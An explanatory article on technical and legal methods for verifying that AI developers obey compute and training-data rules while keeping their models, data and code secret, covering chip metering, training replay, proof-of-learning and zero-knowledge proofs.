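# Verifying that AI developers follow rules without seeing their models, data or code

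## What has to be proved and what has to stay secret

Verifying AI development means checking whether a company or state has followed a rule about how it trains AI models. The rule may come from a law, a treaty or an agreement between competitors. An inspector could settle most questions by reading the developer's training data, code and model weights (the numbers that training produces). Developers resist this because anyone who copies these files has the product. Researchers in cryptography, chip security and AI policy are therefore working on ways for developers to prove compliance while keeping the files private.

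Suppose a developer has just finished a training run under two rules. The run had to stay below 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the training data could not include biological sequences from a banned list. The developer, called the "prover" in this field, reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations and no banned sequences. The "verifier", who may be a regulator, a rival company or a foreign government, has no particular reason to believe this, and the prover will not show its weights, data or code.

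*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats cases like this one as an open research problem. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of people from hardware security, machine learning and policy. It distinguishes three levels of checking.

Compute accounting measures how much arithmetic a run used. Meters on each chip count clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and the chip signs the readings with a private key that never leaves it. A verifier with the matching public key can check that the readings came from that chip. The verifier can add up the readings to get the run's total if they know which chips took part. A prover who leaves a thousand chips off the list understates the total, even if the readings from the other chips are accurate.

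Workload classification separates AI training from other heavy computing, or one stage of a model's life from another. It uses signs such as the number of chips, steady use near peak capacity and the pattern of traffic between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but that figure applies to cooperative cloud systems. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against a prover who disguises the work, which O'Gara and colleagues say is easy to do by adding irrelevant computation or splitting the run across several data centres.

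Detailed workload verification checks the content of a run, such as whether the dataset contains material on weapons or whether the developer carried out a required safety test. The ban on biological sequences requires this kind of verification. A large run uses thousands of chips, and only some of them handle the input data, so a verifier can learn little about the whole dataset from one chip.

### Four requirements

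A complete scheme has to show that the declared training run happened as described, that it met the rule, and that the prover left no training run undeclared, all without revealing anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns the factual claims into numbered subgoals, with two for undeclared runs because a prover can hide one in two kinds of place. It treats confidentiality as a condition on the whole scheme.

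| What the scheme must show | Subgoal in Baker and colleagues | How the developer in the example could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The declared run happened as described | 1.A | It reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations for a run that used 2 × 10²⁵ |
| The declared run met the rule | 1.B | It declares its data truthfully, banned sequences included, and hopes that nobody notices |
| No undeclared run on known chips | 2.A | It trains a second model on a cluster that the verifier knows about |
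| No undeclared clusters | 2.B | It trains in a data centre that the verifier has never heard of |
| Nothing else leaks | A condition on all of them | It complies, and the verifier walks away with its weights |

If all four subgoals hold, no large run can have broken the rule. A rational cheat will target the weakest one, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it there. If a regime catches 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, it will catch a rational cheat about 20% of the time. Baker and colleagues note one exception, which is that small violations under several subgoals can add up to a large one. They suggest leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each subgoal at half the threshold for the whole.

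In the example, the developer is close enough to the limit that a much smaller hidden run could push the total over it. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for one Nvidia H100 chip, 10²⁵ operations would take about 3,200 chips three months. Baker and colleagues define "large-scale" as thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, so a run at the limit barely qualifies. Suppose the developer really did use 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but then moved the model elsewhere and trained it with another 3 × 10²⁴. The total would exceed the limit, but the hidden training would need fewer than a thousand chips for the same three months.

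The data rule is harder still to verify. Training on a few banned sequences in an enormous dataset takes almost no computing time, so methods that account for large-scale compute cannot be expected to detect it. Baker and colleagues consider a rule about 90% of a model's training data within their scope, but say a rule about all of it may not be. Narrower claims can be easier to prove. Showing that a particular model came from a particular training run, for example, does not require a search for hidden data centres.

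The strength of evidence needed depends on who might cheat. O'Gara and colleagues use three settings from earlier work by Aarne and co-authors. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little on defeating the scheme and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid discovery. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very large sums and do not care about being discovered. A company facing a fine probably belongs in one of the first two settings, while rival states could end up in the third.

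Whether a developer cheats covertly or openly affects the choice of hardware. A seal that shows signs of tampering deters a covert cheat, who mainly fears discovery, but an open cheat will break it. The verifier still learns that something is wrong, and Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors already treat a refusal to cooperate as presumptive evidence of a violation. However, a chip meant to block forbidden work no longer does so once its protections are broken. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard because no hardware resists every state. That standard seems right for detecting violations, but too weak for hardware that has to enforce the rules.

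### The basic tools

Most proposals combine the same handful of techniques.

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Changing one character of the data changes the fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal the data, but someone who can guess the data can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two fingerprints.

A commitment is a published value, often a hash, that fixes data so that the prover cannot swap it later. The prover hashes the data together with a secret random number so that nobody can test guesses about the data against the hash. A commitment shows that a dataset has not changed since a certain date, but not that the developer trained on it. To check the training itself, Shavit proposed in 2023 to re-run samples of a recorded training run.

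A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. The developer could use one to prove that the dataset it committed to contains no sequence from the banned list, without showing the verifier the dataset. This requires a great deal of extra computation.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor designed to run a program without letting the machine's operator read or alter it. Both sides inspect the program in advance, the prover feeds in the secret data, and only the agreed result should come out. Existing TEEs, however, have known security holes.

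Remote attestation is a signed report from a chip identifying the software or measurement it holds. It lets a distant verifier confirm that a TEE ran the agreed program unaltered. Anyone who extracts the chip's private key can forge these reports. Chip security has mostly protected owners against outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues stress that here the owner may be the attacker.

### How yes/no answers leak

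Even a flawless TEE reveals some information through its results. Baker and colleagues suggest that tests should output very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail". Such an answer reveals at most one bit, the information needed to decide between two equally likely possibilities. It often reveals less. For example, if a verifier is already 99% sure that a run was legal, the answer reveals only about 0.08 bits on average.

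Several yes-or-no answers can together reveal a secret, though, even if each question looks reasonable on its own. Suppose the verifier knows that the total is below 10²⁵ operations and divides that range into 1,024 equal steps of roughly 10²² operations. If the verifier asks whether the total is above 5 × 10²⁴, either answer eliminates half the steps and leaves 512. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining range leaves 256, then 128, and so on. After ten questions only one step remains, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The prover agreed to show that the run was legal, but has now disclosed its size with an error of at most 0.1% of the limit.

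The same arithmetic shows that short answers protect a model's weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds 16 trillion bits, far too many to extract one yes-or-no answer at a time. But short answers can still reveal small secrets, such as a compute total, a training setting, or whether a certain source is in the dataset. So the two sides have to agree on which questions the verifier may ask, and how many, as well as on the form of the answers.

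That conflicts with the verifier's own need for secrecy. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives the example of a test for knowledge of biological weapons, which may itself contain such knowledge. A developer who knows the test in detail can also train the model to pass it while defying its purpose. Baker and colleagues offer a partial solution, in which the program that both sides have approved limits what the hidden tests can do. For example, it can let them run the model but not read individual weights. The verifier can also reveal more of the tests and accept that cheating becomes easier. No arrangement seems to give both sides everything they want.

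### Reasons for secrecy, and safeguards

The most obvious reason for secrecy is to protect trade secrets. Military users have a stronger reason, since computing hardware is already a major target for espionage and every reporting channel gives spies another way in. O'Gara and colleagues add a reason that matters even if the verifier doesn't care about the developer's profits. Leaks can speed up a race between developers, because rivals learn of each other's breakthroughs and copy them. Fear of leaks can also speed it up, as developers hurry to stay ahead of whatever might get out. A verification scheme that leaks could therefore worsen the danger the rule was meant to reduce.

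Some information needs less protection than the rest. Baker and colleagues regard a list of who owns which data centres as much less sensitive than a record of what ran in them. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

The remaining worry is about the verifier. A government agency that monitors AI chips could learn a lot about companies and citizens, and might gain control over what they compute. Even an honest agency would be an attractive target for hackers. The Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, is a precedent. It had a built-in back door that agencies could use to access voice messages after establishing their authority. Critics objected to the threat to privacy and the weaknesses of the technology, and the chip never came into wide use.

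A scheme that outputs one agreed answer differs from a back door to content only as long as nobody can secretly change the program. O'Gara and colleagues propose several safeguards that bear on this risk. Chips could reject any update to the mechanism unless several countries had approved it. Designers could publish how the mechanism works, though this may also help attackers. Data would leave a chip only with its owner's knowledge and consent, and the mechanism would disclose only narrowly specified facts to as few people as possible.

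Other safeguards limit the reach of the scheme. O'Gara and colleagues would monitor only the highest-risk hardware and leave out gaming chips. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They raise the option of reserving monitoring for catastrophic risks, where no later penalty would be enough, and they want the rules reviewed at least once a year. The remaining safeguards are legal limits on officials, judicial review and protection for whistleblowers. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest that chips could enforce rules locally and report nothing, which is excellent for privacy but requires someone to control a switch inside the chip.

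### The rules in force

Compute thresholds already exist in law, and they rely on self-reporting. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties on risk and security. Article 52 of the same text requires the provider to report the model within two weeks of it crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds a lower, indicative figure of 10²³ operations for counting as a general-purpose model at all, and requires providers to document their computing resources and hand over the documents on request. A verifier could be permitted to ask only whether a run exceeded each of these two figures. The answers would place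 the run in one of three bands and reveal nothing more precise about its compute.

European law instead lets officials look. The European Commission's text of Article 92 provides for evaluations, with access to source code, when the information from a provider is insufficient. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends the possible access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, and this access can match or exceed what the provider's own employees have. Outside experts must keep what they see confidential and maintain security protocols. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

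This may be good enough for a regulator with jurisdiction. But the developer has to trust the inspectors, and the approach doesn't help a rival company or a foreign government, because neither can order anyone to open their files. It also needs staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began.

In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until a new order revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the same figure to define the frontier models it covers. Federal law is unsettled. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. By September, members of Congress had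 introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026).

Ansari compared the EU, the US and the UK in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical way to check whether a reported compute figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

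## Recording a training run and replaying samples of it

A developer that keeps careful records of a training run can let someone else repeat parts of it. If the repeated parts come out as recorded, the records are probably honest, and they show how much compute the run took and what data went in. But the records contain everything the developer wants to keep secret, and a dishonest developer will simply not hand over records of an illegal run. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a design that tries to deal with both problems. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model that took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train.)

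### From a chip's memory to "pass" or "fail"

A large model does not fit on one chip, so during training each chip holds a slice of the current weights in its fast memory. In this design, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, would pause the work at random moments, copy the slice to the prover's own storage and record a hash of it. The copy is called a weight snapshot. The hash would be stored in memory that only the firmware can write to, or on a server that the verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load other weights just before a snapshot.

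A slice holds millions or billions of numbers, which depend almost entirely on the run's settings and the order of its data. A different run is very unlikely to produce the same slice, so one snapshot can tie a chip to a particular run.

Meanwhile the prover keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in training order, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at regular points in the run. The verifier receives only hashes of these files and a statement of which transcript explains which snapshot. The prover has to do this for small runs too, because an unexplained snapshot could come from a run of any size.

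Inspectors then pick chips at random. They visit the data centre, or the prover ships the chips to a neutral site after removing sensitive parts such as storage. For each chip, the inspectors confirm the serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The verifier still needs to know whether the transcripts are genuine. Repeating a whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the verifier selects a few segments, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The prover loads the files for those segments into a trusted cluster, which has no outside connection and no permanent storage. The cluster checks that the files' hashes match those the prover reported earlier. It then starts from the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. If the segment ends at a chip's snapshot, it also compares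 the matching slice. The cluster outputs only "pass" or "fail", and a fail leads to an investigation. Once a transcript has passed, the same cluster can check the rule itself, for example by searching the data for banned sequences.

A little information may leak before this stage, because the verifier may want to know how far the weights moved between checkpoints in order to choose which segments to replay. Shavit suggests that a zero-knowledge proof could confirm those distances without revealing the weights.

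The random inspections only work if the verifier has a complete list of chips to draw from. Shavit therefore wants a registry of chip owners that begins at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips with fine enough features, so an international group could plausibly count the chips leaving them. Owners would report resales and losses. The inspections would also test the registry, since an owner who had secretly sold a chip could not present it.

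### How many chips to inspect

One snapshot from the illegal part of a run is enough to expose it. The number of inspections therefore depends on the chance that a randomly selected chip carries such a snapshot. Shavit's formula is easier to follow in two steps. The chance that a single inspection succeeds is

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

and the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

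s = (Tₘ / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

| Symbol | Meaning | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| H | Compute above which a run counts as large | 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations |
| a | Operations that one chip performs in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹, so H/a is about 115,000 H100-days |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips that the prover owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Monitoring period, within which the verifier wants to catch a finished run | 30 days |
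| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| q | Chance that one inspection finds a snapshot from the run | 0.3% |
| s | Inspections per monitoring period | 63 |

In the worked case, the run needs 115,000 ÷ 365, or about 315 chips for a year, so a chip drawn at random from 100,000 has a 0.315% chance of having taken part. A chip that makes a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of making at least one in 30 days. Multiplying the two probabilities gives q, about 0.3%. To reduce the chance of finding nothing to 10%, the verifier needs about 770 inspections a year, fewer than one for every hundred chips.

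Larger runs are easier to catch. Shavit calculates that, with the same 100,000 chips, catching a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would take 60 inspections a year, while catching one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would take 24,300. Stretching a run over more time with fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Spreading the run over more chips raises the chance of detection.

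Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide scheme. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of about 10²⁵ operations would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, the scheme would need about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with nuclear treaties, had 280 in 2021.

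Some of the assumptions behind these figures favour the cheat. Shavit assumes that chips run at full speed, which lowers the number of chips the illegal run needs. If each chip ran at a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, and about 310 inspections a year would be enough.

Other assumptions favour the verifier. A snapshot from the first H operations proves nothing, because the prover might have stopped there, and a run that ends just above H leaves very few later snapshots to find. The 90% guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least 2H, or about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the worked case. It would not cover a developer who exceeded a limit of 10²⁵ by 20%. Halving H would extend the guarantee to runs of about 10²⁵ operations or more, but would roughly double the inspections, to about 1,540 a year.

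A bigger difficulty is that AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish this from training. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt from logging, so the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. This looks like the weakest point of the design, since anyone planning an undeclared run would put it on the exempt chips. Chips sold before the scheme begins are a similar problem, because many lack the necessary security features and governments may be unable to find them.

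### Proof-of-learning

The replay step builds on a method from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021). The method was originally meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove they had trained it, and to let a company check training it had outsourced to strangers' computers.

In one scheme, the prover saves the weights every k steps and records which data went into each step. The verifier first tests statistically whether the starting weights look like random draws from the distribution that the prover named, then replays selected segments of k steps. A segment passes if the distance between the weights W′ at the end of the replay and the recorded weights W is at most a tolerance δ.

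A tolerance is necessary because even an honest replay does not match the original run exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and chips do not always add numbers in the same order. These differences build up over many steps. The trusted cluster therefore needs the recorded weights themselves and cannot just compare hashes.

Replaying only some segments saves money but can miss small falsifications. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier replays ten at random. If 200 segments are false, the verifier misses all of them about 11% of the time. If ten are false, it misses all of them about 90% of the time. Jia and colleagues replay the segments with the largest changes in the weights, where they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to see. Replaying a sample can support a claim about most of a run, but it is poor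 evidence that nobody added a few banned sequences to one segment.

When the training data is private, Jia and colleagues have the prover publish hashes of it first, then reveal only the data used in the segments the verifier picks. If the verifier replays 1% of the steps in each pass through the dataset, a run with one pass exposes 1% of the data. A run with ten passes in random order exposes nearly 10%, because each pass puts different examples into the chosen steps. The recording also takes up a lot of storage. One checkpoint of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes two terabytes, and an exact replay also needs the running averages that most training algorithms keep alongside the weights.

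### When the prover has the true record

Catching a developer who is hiding a violation is harder than catching a thief who has copied a finished model. The developer has the whole training record, which the thief has never seen, and may be willing to spend more on faking another record than the original run cost. Shavit calls this harder task "proof-of-training-transcript". The verifier must accept true transcripts almost every time, within a set computing budget. No one should be able to get a false transcript reliably accepted without a much larger budget. "False" here means substantially different from the true transcript in its data or settings, so the definition does not cover small lies.

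No known method provably meets this standard. By the time Shavit wrote, researchers had already forged records that passed the original proof-of-learning check. However, *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods for faking the training data leave errors far larger than hardware noise, so a verifier with a tight tolerance can detect the forgeries.

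Shavit offers several defences against forged transcripts. The prover can commit to the settings and data before training starts, with the chip's firmware recording the hash. Nobody knows at that point what the later snapshots will contain, so it is much harder to invent a transcript that leads to them. The rules can also require every run to start from random weights that a public generator produces from a short seed. This stops the prover from choosing a convenient starting point or reporting one long run as several short ones. The verifier can also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity, so that the prover has to commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Secret tests may deter a company that fears exposure, but they cannot rule out a forgery that the verifier has not thought of.

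Committing to the data in advance works well for ordinary training on a fixed collection of text, but poorly for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from its own attempts, so much of the training data does not exist until the run is under way. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard stage in building leading models.

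### Cheaper tests

Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud turned part of this list into working tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They tied the random seed to the dataset. The prover hashes every data point, adds a number of its own choice and hashes the whole list again to get the seed. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single bit of the dataset produces a completely different order, so a prover cannot secretly swap in another dataset afterwards.

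Their other test relies on memorisation. Language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on comparable new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the prover says a batch came just before a certain checkpoint, the advantage on that batch should peak at that checkpoint. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and on models with up to a billion. With only 1% of the data they could spot invented checkpoints, and they could tell when a prover had skipped as little as 5% of a segment's data. The new tests use about 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any replays.

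The memorisation test cannot find data that the prover secretly added, because the verifier does not know what to look for. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, replaying the affected segment revealed added data even when it made up only 5% of the segment. But the verifier has to pick the right segment, and they say that modest additions to a few segments would escape detection. Their method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and it requires the prover to show the verifier its data, weights and code, although they suggest moving the tests into a trusted cluster.

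### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a newer system that does the replaying during training, on the prover's own chips. Its purpose is to make machine-learning research easier to trust, but it addresses much the same problem.

The software writes a record for every update of the weights. The record holds a hash of the data batch, plus short fingerprints of the weights and the training algorithm's internal state before and after the update. To fingerprint the weights, the software multiplies them by a fixed set of random directions and hashes the result, which is fast enough to do at every step. Each record also includes a hash of the one before it, so if someone changes an old record, it will no longer match the hash in the next one.

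After recording each update, the software derives a pseudo-random number from the record and uses it to decide whether to replay the update. The trainer therefore commits to each update before learning whether it will be checked. In the tests, the software replayed 1% of updates. If every replay of a false update exposed it, a trainer who falsified 100 updates would escape with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and one who falsified 300 would escape about 5% of the time. Liu and Sharma's proven worst-case bound is weaker because the fingerprint does not capture every possible change to the weights.

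They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It almost always detected data that had been added, removed or exchanged in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. In the two-GPU tests, training took at most 1.19 times as long and needed at most 1.11 times as much memory. A 19% slowdown would add about 17 days to a three-month run on 3,200 chips. Shavit had warned that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%. Nobody knows yet what the overhead would be on thousands of chips.

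The system also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the program's behaviour or extract or alter its code. That may be good enough for the public leaderboard of research models they built, but it is a strong assumption to make about a state.

The method is less private than the paper's term "privacy-preserving" suggests, because the verifier needs the full initial training state. If the run starts from random weights, this state mainly reveals the model's design, but if the run continues from an existing model, the developer has to hand over that model. The verifier also needs the final weights to confirm that they belong to the record.

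For a rule that bans certain data, the crucial claim is that the data was absent from training. Liu and Sharma describe protection against false claims of this kind only for cases where the developer discloses both the model and the training data. Their summary table, however, lists one such check, that test questions were absent from the training data, as possible when only the weights are public. Either way, a developer that keeps its weights secret cannot use the system as it stands.

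One way around this would be to run the verifier's side inside a trusted cluster. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the checking program ran on a single processor core, so the cluster could be much smaller than one that has to repeat segments of training. They did not try this, and the trainer would still control the signing program.

### Who could build a trusted cluster

In Shavit's design, the cluster has to repeat real training. Replaying 1% of a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 100 H100s about a month. Shavit suggests one cluster for each type of AI chip, since replays match best on similar hardware. A third party that both sides trust could operate the clusters. If no such party exists, the prover and verifier could oversee them jointly.

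For rival states, joint control is probably the only realistic option. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a "neutral mutually verified data center" that the parties build, maintain and secure together. The prover's own data centres produce commitments to the code and data they process. The prover later brings the original files to the neutral site, where both sides can confirm that the files match the commitments. The verifier can bring secret tests, and neither side sees the other's files.

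The parties would also have to trust the chips inside the cluster. Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, and a faithful replay of frontier training needs such chips. Isolation reduces the risk to the prover, because a hidden function in a chip has few ways to send anything out, but it gives the verifier less protection against a chip that produces a false "pass". Cryptographic proofs would avoid the need for a trusted cluster, though in 2023 Shavit judged them far too slow for large training runs.

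Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on AI development in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. Their overview of possible agreements rates such rules as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of work. That work has to include designing the neutral data centre, because they still list a roadmap for it among the topics for further research. They also don't settle where to build it, which is a sensitive choice because the host country could keep the building if it left the agreement.

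## Zero-knowledge proofs of training and of finished models

Replay needs a trusted cluster, which rival states would have to build and guard together. Zero-knowledge proofs need no such cluster. The prover does all the secret work on its own machines and sends the verifier a file that can be checked without trusting those machines. But proving that a neural network ran correctly takes tens to thousands of times as long as running it, and no system has yet proved the whole training run of a large language model.

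### From a network to a set of equations

The computation in a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights (a matrix) and passes the results through a simple function. To prove that a certain model produced a certain output, the prover first commits to the model's weights in a way that later lets it prove the result of a calculation on them without revealing them.

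Next, the prover rewrites the network in whole numbers. A weight of 0.37 might become 370, with the factor of 1,000 recorded separately. Each layer becomes a long list of equations such as y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the x's are the layer's inputs. To keep numbers from growing too large, the proof system works with their remainders after division by a fixed prime p. But a false equation can still hold for the remainders. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by keeping both sides of every equation below p. For example, a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers reaches about 2²⁹, which is safely below a prime of about 2³¹.

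Functions such as square roots and exponentials are awkward to write as equations, so the system lists all valid input-output pairs in a table. The prover then shows that every pair it used appears there.

Checking the equations one by one would mean repeating the whole computation, so proof systems use random checks. Suppose the prover says that multiplying matrices A and B gives C. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A(Br) with Cr. If each matrix has 16,384 rows and columns, as some in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B do, the check takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion. If any entry of C is wrong, the two results match with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion.

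In a zero-knowledge proof the verifier cannot see the matrices, so it needs a more elaborate check. Most provers for large language models use the "sumcheck", which *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes as a series of short rounds of random questions. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes n rounds, so a billion terms take about 30. The prover uses sumchecks to turn a claim about the last layer's output into claims about that layer's inputs and weights. It then does the same for the layer before, and so on back to the model's input. The verifier checks the claims about the weights against the commitment, and random masking hides what the prover's answers would otherwise reveal.

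The prover does much more work than the verifier. Many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are fastest with 8 or 16 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The job fits on one 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

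### The trouble with floating-point numbers

Rounding differences arise in replays because GPUs train models with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. For example, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only the even whole numbers between 256 and 512. If a chip rounded to this format after each addition, it would get 256 for 256 + 1 + 1 when adding from left to right, because each 1 would be rounded away. It would get 258 if it added the two ones first. Real GPUs keep running totals in a longer format, which makes the discrepancies smaller but does not remove them.

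Replay can allow for such differences with a tolerance, but the random check of C cannot. Computing A(Br) and Cr adds numbers in different orders, so a C computed honestly in floating point would usually fail the check.

The most common solution is to convert the model to whole numbers, which changes it slightly, and prove the converted version's calculations. In Solberg's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the original agreed on the most likely next token (a word or word fragment) 86.3% of the time. A company that wants to prove its chatbot's answers can run the converted model for its customers. The mismatch is more serious for training, because the rule applies to the run that took place on the GPUs, and a proof about a converted copy covers a different calculation.

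The prover can also write the rounding as equations, but this takes a great deal of computation. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) compares the two options for one token passing through one of the 48 blocks in a model the size of Qwen-14B. The whole-number proof took 95 seconds, while the floating-point proof would take an estimated 33.9 hours, nearly 1,300 times as long.

### Proving the process of training

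A proof of training covers every training step. In each step, the model processes some data, and the trainer's software calculates how each weight should change and updates it. This kind of proof can help check both rules in the running example. The model's size and the number of steps determine the compute. The proof also ties the final weights to a committed dataset, and a second proof could show that the dataset contains no banned sequence.

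*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs of training as showing that a model was trained according to a public algorithm. A developer would therefore have to disclose its training method, which may be one of its most valuable secrets.

The early systems worked only on small networks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen (2024) needed 882 seconds to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier with about 10 million weights. Speed varies greatly with the network and the proof system. Another system, zkDL, took under a second per step on a different network of similar size.

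*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites an estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues in 2025, that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. At that rate, proving the three-month run from the example would take the same 3,200 chips about 125,000 years.

VeriLoRA (2026) handled much larger models by proving a less computationally demanding kind of training, low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. It takes about 250 seconds to prove one such step for a model with 13 billion weights. A thousand steps would take nearly three days on one GPU, which a developer might accept for a small fine-tuning job. But when Xia and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-weight model, proving a step took 5,000 to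 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, changes every weight and uses far more data per step.

### Proving a property of the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid this cost by leaving the training out. Their system, zkLLMPoT (October 2026), proves how a finished model scores on a test:

1. The verifier chooses the type of test and the range of scores that will count as a pass. The test could measure how well the model predicts text in some field, how likely it is to refuse certain requests, or how its performance differs between two groups.
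2. The prover turns the test and the model's publicly known architecture into a fixed set of equations, then commits to the weights.
3. Only now does the verifier pick the test texts and send them to the prover.
4. The prover runs the model on them and commits to the intermediate results. It then proves, layer by layer from the output back to the input, that the committed weights give the score it reports.
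5. The verifier checks the proof and accepts if the score is in the agreed range.

The order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test texts. The developer can still prepare for the type of test, which it knows from the start. Once it has received the texts, it can also train its next model on them, so the verifier needs new texts for each new model.

Proving a score on 512 tokens took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. Liang and colleagues benchmarked only the main operations, each separately on artificial data, and added up the results, so a complete proof for a real model could take longer. These times also exclude the commitment, which the developer needs to make only once. At the rate they measured, it would take about half an hour for the largest model. Their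 method uses a whole-number copy of the weights.

Proving a finished model's score cannot show whether its training stayed within a compute limit. The proof's equations include no training steps, so producing it takes the same amount of computation however long the training lasted. If the limit were 10²⁵ operations, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ and one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ could have identical scores.

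A zero-knowledge proof of a finished model cannot establish whether the developer trained it on banned data. The verifier could test how well the model predicts a banned sequence, since a suspiciously good prediction suggests that the model memorised it. But a model can train on a sequence without memorising it, and a developer could later train the model to predict the sequence badly. The test would also require the verifier to send the banned sequence to the developer. Proofs of finished models work better for rules about the model itself, such as a minimum score on a safety test, if the developer is willing to make the architecture public.

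A rule that models must pass a test also requires the developer to deploy the model that passed. Proofs that individual answers came from that model can show this, and they have improved quickly. Earlier systems handled models with up to about 13 billion weights. In November 2026, Solberg's Sable proved a forward pass of Qwen2.5-32B over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, 41 to 50 times as long as running the pass itself. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the weights and handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. By default, each FlashProve proof checks only one output token.

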